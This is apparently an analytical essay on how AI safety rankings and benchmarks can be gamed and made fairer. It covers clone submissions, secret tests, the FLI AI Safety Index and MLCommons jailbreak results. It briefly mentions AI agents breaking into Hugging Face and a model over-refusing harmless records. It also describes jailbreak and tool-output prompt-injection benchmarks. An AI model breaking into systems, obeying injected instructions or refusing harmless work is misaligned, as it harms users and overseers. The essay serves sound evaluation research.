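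Adding a clone has two effects. The clone gets its own set of votes, which gives its developer another chance at a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, and it always helps the developer. The clone is also compared with all the other models, which changes their estimated scores and can help or hurt its developer. This new-competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes.

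Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so that each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 entries, and its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues prove a more general result for the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. If a model has a realistic chance of winning, and its developer isn't already certain to win, then entering an extra copy of it improves the developer's chance once there are enough models and votes.

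A simulation estimated the effect of cloning on real rankings. It treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and generated votes with up to five clones of each model. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The largest gains were in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and many models had similar scores. Models at the very top or bottom gained little. The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so these gains came entirely from chance.

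### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a procedure called You-Rank-We-Rank, which removes most of this advantage without requiring anyone to detect clones:

1. Each developer submits its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. The evaluator collects votes and estimates a score for every model in the usual way.
3. The evaluator goes down each developer's list and gives every model the lowest score among itself and the models listed above it.
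4. The evaluator ranks all the models by these corrected scores.

Suppose developer J lists three versions in the order J1, J2, J3, and developer K has one model.

| Model | J's own order | Estimated score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| J2 | 2 | 1,070 | 1,050 |
| J3 | 3 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| K | – | 1,060 | 1,060 |

J2 has the highest estimated score. But J had said that J1 was better than J2, so the procedure lowers J2's score to J1's, and K then comes first. J3 already scored below J1 and J2, so its score doesn't change.

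A developer's highest corrected score is therefore always the score of the version it listed first. Under this procedure, Cohere would have had to choose in advance which of its two Aya copies to list first. If it had chosen the copy that later scored 1,069, it would have kept that score. If it had chosen the other, both would have received 1,052. The copies were identical, so the two outcomes were equally likely, and Cohere's expected top score would have been 1,060.5, the same as if it had submitted a single copy. Under the ordinary ranking, Cohere would have had a model at 1,069 either way.

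The introduction to Hays and colleagues' paper says that a developer's possible gain from clones shrinks with the square root of *s*, the number of votes per pair of models. Going from 25 to 100 votes per pair would then halve the most it could gain. Their detailed proof is less generous. It limits the new-competitor effect to

*C*/√*m* + *Cₘ*/√*s*

where *m* is the number of models. Collecting more votes shrinks only the second term, so the guarantee also needs a large number of models. The paper gives no values for *C* and *Cₘ*, and *Cₘ* can itself grow with the number of models. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect but can't tell an evaluator how many places a clone might gain.

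The guarantee can be much stronger in a safety test if the evaluator scores each model separately, because adding a clone then doesn't change anyone else's score. The developer's best corrected score is still that of the version it listed first, however many others it enters. Clones therefore give no advantage in the overall ranking, even with few models and few tests. This follows from the procedure, but nobody seems to have tried it on safety scores.

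In the simulations on Arena data, You-Rank-We-Rank reduced the average gain from clones to almost nothing, even with five of them. A few models, mostly in the middle of the ranking, still rose by up to two places. In all six categories, the final order was also closer to the true one than under the ordinary method. When Hays and colleagues added errors to the developers' own rankings, the procedure kept its advantage until the number of pairs of models in the wrong order was about as large as the number of models.

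### When a developer would misreport its order

You-Rank-We-Rank gives some developers a reason to list their models in the wrong order. Suppose a developer has a closed model with a true quality of 1,062 and an open-weight model at 1,060. Neither can win the overall ranking, but the open model could come first among open-weight models. If the developer correctly lists the closed model first and that model happens to score 1,045, the open model can't score above 1,045 either. The developer avoids this risk by listing the open model first.

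More votes make such accidents rarer, so honesty becomes nearly the best choice. However, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that with more votes, clones also bring less advantage and the procedure is less needed. They suggest applying the correction separately within each category. The closed model's bad luck then can't affect the open-weight ranking, and a developer that enters each model once has no reason to lie about the order. But two models may appear in opposite orders in different categories, which could confuse readers.

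Developers may also make honest mistakes about which of their models is better. If J2 in the table is better than J1, the procedure wrongly pulls it down, and extra votes won't correct this. One variant applies the developer's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap, so the evaluator ignores that order when there is enough evidence to separate two models.

A developer could also enter one clone, see its score, and then enter another listed above it, repeating this until one did well. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. An evaluator could prevent it by fixing each developer's list before the test starts and treating anything added later as an entry for the next round.

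### Choosing a rule for a safety ranking

You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't solve the problem that Singh and colleagues found, because Hays and colleagues assume no pre-release testing. A developer could test 27 versions under code names and submit only the luckiest. Its list would contain a single model, so the procedure would have nothing to correct. The evaluator needs another rule for results that developers see before they decide what to submit.

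| Rule | Many unreleased versions | Many copies entered openly | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every score | Readers see how many attempts there were, but the best score is still too high | No effect | Exposes models that developers may never release |
| Limit submissions | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Developers can test elsewhere |
| Retest the chosen version on fresh data | Removes the gain from luck | Removes it if each developer chooses one version | Needs a second test |
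| You-Rank-We-Rank | No effect | Removes most or all of the gain | Developers may list models in the wrong order |

Publishing every score doesn't remove the advantage of submitting many versions. In Hays and colleagues' model, every score is already public, yet developers still benefit from submitting clones because people look at the top of the ranking. Full publication would help readers correct for the number of attempts, but most won't do so. The evaluator could instead give each developer the average score of all its versions, but this would penalize developers for testing early versions that they later improved.

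Limiting submissions also leaves much of the problem in place, because the first few versions bring most of the gain. Three attempts still produce an expected excess of 0.85 standard errors, more than half of what ten produce. A developer can also run similar tests privately and submit only the three versions it likes best. Limits still help control the evaluator's costs.

Retesting is the best single remedy. Suppose B tries ten identical versions and the best scores 86.6%. If the evaluator tests that version again and uses only the new result, B can expect its true score of 83%. If the chosen version is safer than the others, it can expect a higher score on the new test too, so developers still benefit from choosing a safer version. The number of earlier attempts no longer matters, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it.

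The retest works only if the developer chooses the version beforehand and the evaluator publishes the result even if it is worse. There can also be only one retest, because a developer that could ask for ten and keep the best would regain the advantage of submitting many versions.

The retest also needs new tasks. This is less of a problem on Arena, where users keep bringing new prompts, but many safety tests use a fixed list of tasks. If a version did well partly because the list happened to suit it, running the same list again would reproduce much of that luck. Exact clones probably gain little on a fixed list, especially at temperature zero. But slightly retrained versions will fail on different tasks, and the one that scores best will look safer than it is. The evaluator should draw the new tasks from the same mix of conditions as the first test and keep them from developers until the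 retest.

As with AILuminate, the retested version must also be the one people use. Singh and colleagues note that Arena couldn't guarantee that a model in its ranking matched the one the developer sold. Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public. A safety evaluator could require the same confirmation from every developer and check it by buying ordinary access and repeating some of the tests.

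If each developer has one place in the ranking, the simplest rule is that each developer names one widely used version and is scored on a single fresh test of it. You-Rank-We-Rank would give the same result, because it sets a developer's best score to that of the version listed first. The full procedure is more useful when a developer sells several models and the evaluator has to rank them all. The evaluator should then finalize the lists before the retest and apply the correction separately within each category of model.

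## Keeping the evaluator's own tests secret or random

Retesting a model on fresh tasks works only if its developer hasn't seen them. In a private test, the evaluator hides the tasks or their scoring weights from developers until scoring. The usual argument for private tests is that published questions and answers end up in training data. A developer can also tune its model to the kinds of task on a published test, and fresh tasks of the same kinds won't reveal this. For example, if everyone knows that a safety test covers only chats and coding agents, developers have little reason to make their models safe on voice calls.

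*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator that hides which tasks it will use can get developers to work on risks the evaluator itself doesn't know about.

### The evaluation game

The model starts with a finite universe of tasks, *F*, which contains everything people might need an AI model to do well. A task *f* can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark, and *f*(θ) is the score of model θ on it. Each task has a social relevance μ(*f*), which is the chance that people run into it. The evaluator wants a model with a high average score across everything that matters:

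*u*(θ) = Σ μ(*f*) *f*(θ), summed over all tasks in *F*

The evaluator knows of some tasks, the developer knows of others, and some tasks are unknown to both. Each has working tests for only some of the tasks it knows of. The developer doesn't know exactly which tests the evaluator has.

The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will calculate the score and how it will pick tasks, including any random draw.
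2. The developer chooses its model.
3. The evaluator makes the draw and publishes the score, which is the developer's payoff.

Suppose chats make up 50% of what matters, agent tasks 30% and voice calls 20%, and the evaluator has no tests for voice calls. If the evaluator publishes its list of tests, the developer will know that its model's behavior on calls can't affect its score, so it will have no reason to work on them.

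Theorem 2.3 generalises this to any fixed published list that leaves out part of the universe. For some set of tasks and some social relevance, the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. The proof adds one unlisted task so important that the model best at it is also best overall. This shows only that a published list can fail. If work on chats also made voice calls safer, the gap in the list might do very little harm.

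### Why a hidden test can cover more

Now suppose the evaluator hides its collection of tests, waits until the developer has chosen a model, and scores the model on one task drawn at random. The developer can no longer aim at a known list, so its best choice is the model with the highest average score under its own beliefs π(*f*) about which task will be drawn. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the task is a voice call, making the model safer on calls raises its expected score.

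Hiding the collection can work even if the evaluator has no voice tests, as long as the developer thinks it might have some. If the developer correctly guesses that the collection contains only chats and agent tasks, secrecy won't get the developer to work on calls.

Theorem 2.7 limits the loss when the developer's beliefs are wrong:

*u*(best model) − *u*(chosen model) ≤ 4*B* × TV(μ, π)

*B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance between μ and π, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose the developer expects 55% chats, 35% agent tasks and 10% voice calls, and these differ from the true shares by 5, 5 and 10 percentage points. Then TV is 10%, and if *B* is 30 points, the loss is at most 12 points.

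The factor of four can be cut to two. Under the developer's own beliefs, the chosen model does at least as well as the best one, so only the differences between μ and π can cause a loss. Those differences add up to twice TV, and each adds at most *B* times its size to the loss. The loss in the example is therefore at most 6 points. Truong and colleagues don't give this tighter version, which matters because the loss can never exceed *B*, so their limit is no use to an evaluator once TV reaches 25%.

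The theorem is also hard to apply because the evaluator can't observe the developer's beliefs, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that expects strange tests might put its effort into tasks that hardly matter. No test design helps with risks that neither side has thought of.

When an evaluator tests only once, the developer's incentive comes entirely from the tasks being secret, and the number of tasks doesn't affect it. The developer's expected score is the same whether the evaluator averages over one hidden task, fifty or its whole collection. The evaluator should therefore use the whole collection, because that gives the least noisy score. Using only a few tasks makes sense only if the evaluator will test again later.

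### Leaks and corrections

In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws *k* tasks each round, and the developer sees them after the score comes out. If the scores on different tasks have variance σ² and the evaluator's collection has *N* tasks, the variance of the published average is

σ²/*k* × (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1)

This is close to σ²/*k* when *k* is much smaller than *N*. More tasks make the score less noisy, but they also show the developer more of what the evaluator tends to test. After enough rounds without a voice call, the developer will conclude that calls don't come up and stop working on them.

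By Theorem 3.5, the loss after *t* rounds is at most 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|), where *k* is the number of tasks drawn per round and |*F*| is the number of tasks in the universe. With 400 tasks and 10 drawn per round, the fraction *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|) is 2.4% after one round and 50% after 40. The limit exceeds *B* from round 14 onward and no longer restricts the loss.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match social relevance. The result also depends on how firmly the developer holds those beliefs. The proof gives them as much weight as 400 observed tasks, but the theorem as stated gives them the weight of only one. With that weight, the fraction would reach 91% after the first ten tasks, so a developer that learns quickly could undo the benefit of secrecy in a single round.

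Leaks do harm only because the evaluator's tests have gaps. If the evaluator drew tasks in proportion to their social relevance, a developer that learned the pattern would work on the right things. The remedy is to keep closing the gaps. In the model, the evaluator finds an under-tested area each round and moves a share ρ (the correction rate) of its testing to tasks around that area. It is more likely to find larger gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for gaps through incident reports, reviews of coverage, and checks on whether the ranking changes with a different subset of tasks. If ρ is 0.1, 35% of the original mix of tasks remains after ten rounds and about 10% after 22. As the mix changes, what the developer learned in early rounds also goes out of date.

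Truong and colleagues describe this as recovering alignment in the long run, but the guarantee in Theorem 4.2 leaves a remainder. The remainder disappears only if each correction spreads across everything people care about in the right proportions, and real corrections fix one gap at a time. In their numerical check, the remainder was about 0.4 while the simulated losses were below 0.01, so the guarantee is much weaker than the simulated result.

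### How many tasks to draw

To balance noise against leaks, Truong and colleagues add the two costs and choose the number of tasks that minimises the total:

*L*(*k*) = σ²/*k* + *k*/(ρ|*F*| + *k*)

*k*\* = σρ|*F*| / (√(ρ|*F*|) − σ)

The leak term levels off because old observations become outdated, so the developer never has more than about *k*/ρ useful ones. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1), ρ|*F*| is 40 and *k*\* is 0.5 × 40 / (6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4.

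| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Noise cost | Leak cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 29 points | 0.083 | 0.070 | **0.153** |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 8 points | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.003 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

I wouldn't use this formula to design a ranking. Developer A's reweighted score is 6 points higher than developer B's, but a standard error of 29 points is too large for that lead to be meaningful.

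The formula also adds a variance to a limit on lost welfare as if they were in the same units. If we measure scores in percentage points instead of fractions, the variance grows by a factor of 10,000 and the loss by a factor of 100. The best number of tasks then jumps from 3.4 to about 151, although the test hasn't changed. Before using the formula, an evaluator has to decide how much noise it would accept to avoid a given loss.

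Truong and colleagues compared the number of tasks given by the formula with the best number in their simulation. At a correction rate of 0.01, the formula gave 9.7 and the simulation gave 3. At a rate of 0.1, the formula gave 11.5 and the simulation gave 34. They consider this close enough to be useful, partly because the total cost hardly changed over a wide range at the higher rate. But the formula was off by a factor of about three in both cases, in opposite directions. They also set the standard deviation to about 1.4, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1.

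In general, the faster an evaluator corrects gaps in its test, the more tasks it can reveal, because it loses less from each one.

### The simulation on MMLU-Pro

The simulation used real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Truong and colleagues used 48 AI test takers' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on each of eight skills. These skills are statistical patterns in who gets which questions right, so they don't correspond neatly to subjects like law or physics. The game used a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, which required only four of the skills. The developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight, so improving one skill meant giving up some of another.

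The developer neglected the four skills that the evaluator's published tasks didn't cover, however many tasks there were. When the evaluator kept its test hidden, the result came close to the best possible if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to train on.

Truong and colleagues ran the repeated game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. With a correction rate of 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first, then fell. Across all the combinations they tried, the total loss over the 200 rounds ranged from less than 0.1 to nearly 8. It was highest when the evaluator drew many tasks and rarely corrected its gaps, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

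Only the link between questions and skills comes from real data. The developer and the evaluator are simulated and follow the rules of the model, so the results can't show that real developers would respond this way. MMLU-Pro also doesn't test safety. The fixed budget is a strong assumption for safety training, since training an AI to refuse harmful requests in chats may well make it safer on voice calls too.

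A correction rate of 0.1 per round may also be optimistic. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. For most evaluators, the obstacle is the work of adding new tests, since plenty already exist.

### More than one developer

The game has a single developer that wants the highest expected score, so it doesn't establish that several developers would be ranked correctly. Competition for first place can even give developers a reason to prefer a less safe model. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of task. Developer L's model is safe in 80% of tasks of each kind. Developer M's is safe in 82% of two kinds and 20% of the third, for an average of about 61%. If the evaluator picks one kind at random and tests both models on it thoroughly, M will come first two times out of three. A developer that cares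 mainly about winning would therefore prefer M's model.

If the test always included all three kinds, L would win. A ranking should therefore cover every known condition in fixed proportions and randomize only the tasks within each condition.

The evaluator should also draw the same secret tasks for every developer. Suppose A scores 98% on chats and 80% on agent tasks, while B scores 96% and 70%, and the evaluator picks one of the two kinds of task at random. If it draws separately for each developer, there is a one in four chance that A gets agent tasks and B gets chats, and B then wins by 96% to 80%. With a shared draw, A wins on either kind of task. Apart from random variation in the models' answers, a shared draw can't rank a developer that is better at every task below a worse one.

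Shared tasks also help with larger tests. If the evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from an even mix, separately for A and B, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If A and B tend to fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, a shared draw reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of tasks would. This reduction is calculated from the standard formula for the variance of a difference, because Truong and colleagues consider only one developer's score. The benefit is smaller when developers fail on different tasks, and a shared draw makes the comparison noisier if one tends to fail where the other succeeds.

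Shared tasks are also easier to leak, because a developer tested in March could learn tasks that its rivals will face in June, so the evaluator should test everyone at about the same time. Even an unpublished test may not stay secret, since testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, notes that these tasks could end up in fine-tuning data, and that even developers who want to filter them out may find it hard. For open models, the evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own computers.

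### When a private test measures the wrong thing

Secrecy can also make a score less accurate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026), which shares authors with *Strategic Evaluation*, describes a simulated market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of users. Each developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently, and users' satisfaction depends on how far a model has the abilities they need.

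Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the users whose needs most resemble that benchmark. They compared five arrangements:

- all benchmarks public
- eight public, three partly private and two fully private
- all partly private
- all fully private
- a control in which all were private but kept their public weights

For each arrangement, they ran the 40-round simulation 50 times with developers that followed simple rules and 10 times with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator.

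In the runs with Claude, going from all public to all private narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. It widened on these three in all ten runs. In the rule-based runs, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, and the exception, Adversarial Robustness, changed very little either way. On the Safety Evaluation benchmark, the gap narrowed in all ten runs with Claude and in 46 of the 50 rule-based runs.

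The gap widened on some benchmarks because a private test in this simulation weights abilities differently from its public version. Clinical Reasoning mostly measures knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more, so developers' models become better at reasoning than at knowledge. The private version of Clinical Reasoning shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning, which raises scores without making the models better for doctors.

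Suppose a developer scores 70 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge. With public weights of 35% and 65%, its overall score is 57. If the private test weights them equally, its score is 60. If doctors' satisfaction is 55 in both cases, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 2 points to 5. The same could happen with a safety test if its secret tasks measured general reasoning more than its published ones did.

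The control supports this explanation. When private tests kept the public weights, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern.

Dave and colleagues are right to present these results as hypotheses, because they chose the benchmark weights by hand and the results depend on which benchmarks and users are included. When the starting set included a test of specialist expertise, the gap on Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. If only user groups with a strong need for safety are counted, the gap on four of the 13 benchmarks switches between narrowing and widening.

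The study also doesn't test the main claim of *Strategic Evaluation*, that secrecy changes what developers work on. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The developers' abilities barely differed between public and private tests.

Still, an evaluator can easily act on the results. It should publish the mix of conditions that the ranking represents and keep only the individual tasks secret. That gives up some of the uncertainty that makes a hidden test work in *Strategic Evaluation*. To preserve some uncertainty, the evaluator could reserve a small part of each test for unannounced conditions and report those results separately so they can't distort the main score. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

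### Who checks a secret test

When a test is secret, outsiders can't check it for wrong answers, ambiguous questions or tasks that favour one developer, so readers have to trust the evaluator. *Strategic Evaluation* assumes an evaluator that acts in society's interest, but real ones also need money. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies running private tests often do business with the developers they test. They also warn that bias can arise without dishonesty. If a company sells training data to developers and uses the same experts to judge its tests, those experts will tend to prefer models trained on the company's data.

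Developers that pay an evaluator may also get an early look at its tests. Dave and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI helped fund, as a real example of developer sponsorship, which can give the sponsor information before its competitors. They also ran a small simulation in which developers could pay for extra submissions and for early information about private weights. In the two runs with Claude, the gap between scores and satisfaction grew by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two runs are too few to establish an effect. Selling early access still defeats the purpose of a private test, so an evaluator that keeps its tasks secret should also keep them from its funders.

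An evaluator can publish its methods without revealing its tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that publishing individual test items speeds up contamination, while publishing procedures can improve accountability without exposing items still in use. MLCommons follows roughly this approach. Its ordinary AILuminate safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. MLCommons is more secretive about its jailbreak test, because published attacks would help attackers as well as developers who want to train for the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the policy for a release covering eight open-weight systems and 11 kinds of hazard.

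| | Public | Only for authorised auditors and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The classification of attacks and how MLCommons selects them | The specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| Scoring | The stages, the rules for judging a response and the measured error rates | The AI judges, their instructions and their decision thresholds |
| Results | Overall results for each system; results by hazard and by type of attack for all systems together | Each system's results by hazard and by type of attack; prompts, responses and human annotations |

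This seems a reasonable compromise for the attacks and the scoring. The limits on results are a bigger problem for a ranking, because a reader who sees only an overall result for each system can't reweight it for a different mix of hazards or tell whether a highly ranked system is weak on the hazard that matters to them.

But MLCommons has a good reason for these limits in this release. It used only 24 base prompts per hazard, and its AI judges made more errors than it had aimed for, so it couldn't attach proper margins of error to each system's results by hazard. It plans to publish most of these results once it has those margins. The likely exception is indiscriminate weapons, for which Maple and colleagues expect to keep publishing only the combined results for all systems, because the worst possible misuse would be catastrophic.

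The policy's main weakness is that few people have used the access it offers auditors. The only example Maple and colleagues give is a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that make AI models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. I have no reason to think this affected the results, but a review by someone with no stake in the ranking would be more convincing.

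An outside auditor could check a secret test without making it public. The evaluator would give the auditor the tasks and their weights before the test, so that the evaluator couldn't change them after seeing who was ahead. Afterwards, the auditor would check a sample of tasks for errors, rescore some of the answers and confirm that every developer had faced the same tasks. The evaluator could also publish tasks once it retires them, so that outsiders could at least find its mistakes later, but it shouldn't publish jailbreaks that still work.

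## Checking a published safety ranking

Anyone can check a ranking against its published methodology, even though few readers will audit a secret test. Six questions cover most of the problems described so far.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Were conditions equal? | Every model took the same tasks with the same tools, safeguards and number of attempts | Developers supplied their own results |
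| Does the evaluator state the reference mix? | A list of conditions with the share of each | An average of whatever results exist |
| How does it score missing results? | A rule announced in advance | Gaps drop out of the average |
| How many versions did each developer try? | One version, chosen before a fresh test | The best of an unknown number |
| Does the score measure safety? | A model that gives the same answer every time scores badly | A model can score well by refusing everything |
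| Are the differences larger than the noise? | Margins of error, or a range of ranks for each developer | Exact ranks with no margins |

If the methodology doesn't answer a question, readers should assume the least favorable answer, as an evaluator should when a developer withholds a result. Hardly any ranking will pass on all six questions, so the check is mainly useful for working out which conclusions a ranking can support. The answers are very different for two publications from 2026.

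### Rating companies: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition came out in July but only covers evidence up to 3 June, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

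Staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
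|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The index mostly rates companies' practices rather than their models' behavior. Only four of the 37 indicators are models' scores on safety benchmarks. Most of the others cover things like safety frameworks, outside testing and whistleblower policies. The four benchmark indicators are in the current harms domain with five others, such as user privacy and military use. If the experts weighted all nine equally, benchmark scores would determine about 7% of the overall grade.

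Meta ranks fourth overall but got a D- for current harms, lower than the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got. An official deciding which companies to inspect might reasonably start from the overall grade, but a business choosing a model for a customer helpline shouldn't.

The experts also had more evidence about some companies than others. In April the institute sent every company a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record, for example on whistleblower protection and outside testing. Five companies answered, which gave the experts more information about them in several domains. Answering is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If the experts weighted those ten equally, getting an A+ instead of an F on this indicator would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. Z.ai, which answered, is 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so fifth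 place could easily depend on the survey. But the survey can't explain the rest of the order. If the institute dropped the whole information-sharing domain and averaged the other five, only those two companies could swap places.

The ranking has no fixed rule for other missing evidence. Several companies had neither a public whistleblower policy nor any reported case of retaliation. Some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no known incidents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company could therefore gain from a good policy that it ignores. However, the experts criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud for whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies.

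Each domain counts for a sixth of the score, but the indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. The institute wanted experts to emphasise what they considered most critical, and it admits that this makes grades less consistent between experts. The choice of indicators can also bias the scores. Half of the information-sharing indicators record whether a company signed or submitted something, and one of these covers a G7 reporting scheme that the three Chinese companies had less reason to join. To reduce this kind of bias, the institute gave the experts a summary of how Chinese regulation works.

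### Rating models: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons' Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, measures behaviour directly. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems: Google's Gemma 3N E4B and Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 2.5 7B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. They name each system and its developer and give each system an overall grade, but they don't rank developers or give Google a combined score for its two systems.

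The benchmark leaves out closed models, so nobody can use it to compare ChatGPT with Claude, for example. MLCommons excluded them because it can control what happens to its prompts when it tests open models, and because the terms of some closed services may forbid attacks. It chose the most-downloaded chat models on the Hugging Face website, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes, so that others could repeat the selection. Developers didn't submit anything, which also answers the question about multiple versions.

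Each system received 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak attacks. MLCommons used twelve attacks but left one out of the results because its AI judges couldn't handle it. Across all eight systems, 11.1% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.7% under attack.

Conditions were nearly equal, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which helped generate the prompts for one attack and was one of three models that MLCommons used to choose the most effective settings for all the attacks. Maple and colleagues discovered after testing that Qwen had helped generate the prompts. They calculate that removing that attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade, but the calculation doesn't account for Qwen's role in choosing the settings.

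The grades compare each system's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference system. The last column shows what each grade would mean if the reference system gave unsafe responses 20% of the time.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe responses, if the reference has 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | Up to 10% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 10% to 30% |
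| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate | 30% to 60% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 60% or more |

MLCommons grades this way because its AI judges make mistakes, and a comparison cancels the mistakes that affect all systems equally. On a set of responses that people had also labelled, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the main test, because at 37.9% even a perfectly safe system would appear unsafe about twice as often as the overall rate under attack. Maple and colleagues don't estimate the actual share, but they warn against treating the percentages as precise.

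A relative grade also depends on which systems are in the test. The reference is the second-safest of the small systems on plain requests. MLCommons aimed for five small systems but had only three after its hosting service changed its offerings. Adding two more would have left the reference unchanged or replaced it with a safer system, so grades on plain requests would have stayed the same or become stricter.

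The "resilience gap", the rise in unsafe responses under attack, is also a poor basis for ranking systems. A system that goes from 30% unsafe to 32% has a smaller gap than one that goes from 2% to 8%, but it is far less safe. The gap can misrank hazards too. Sexual content has a gap of −2.6 points and violent crime 15.1, yet under attack the systems gave slightly more unsafe responses about sexual content (17.7% compared with 16.7%). The average gaps in version 0.5 (19.8 points) and version 1.0 (7.6 points) don't show progress over time because the systems, requests, attacks and judges all changed between versions.

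DeepSeek got an F in the *AI Safety Index*, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of three systems that gave fewer unsafe responses to requests rewritten as attacks than to plain requests. These results don't conflict, because the index mainly graded the company's practices and covered an older model, V3.2. The lower rate under attack also may not show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro resists attacks, since the model could have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judges could have failed to understand its answers.

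### What a high score rewards

A published score may measure something narrower than its name suggests. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 study of agent-safety benchmarks, tested whether one benchmark's score can stand in for another's when choosing a model. It ran four benchmarks with their official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe actions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models that completed all three.

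Each of these benchmarks had a different leader. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge, where it called almost every record unsafe, including 96% of the harmless ones. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

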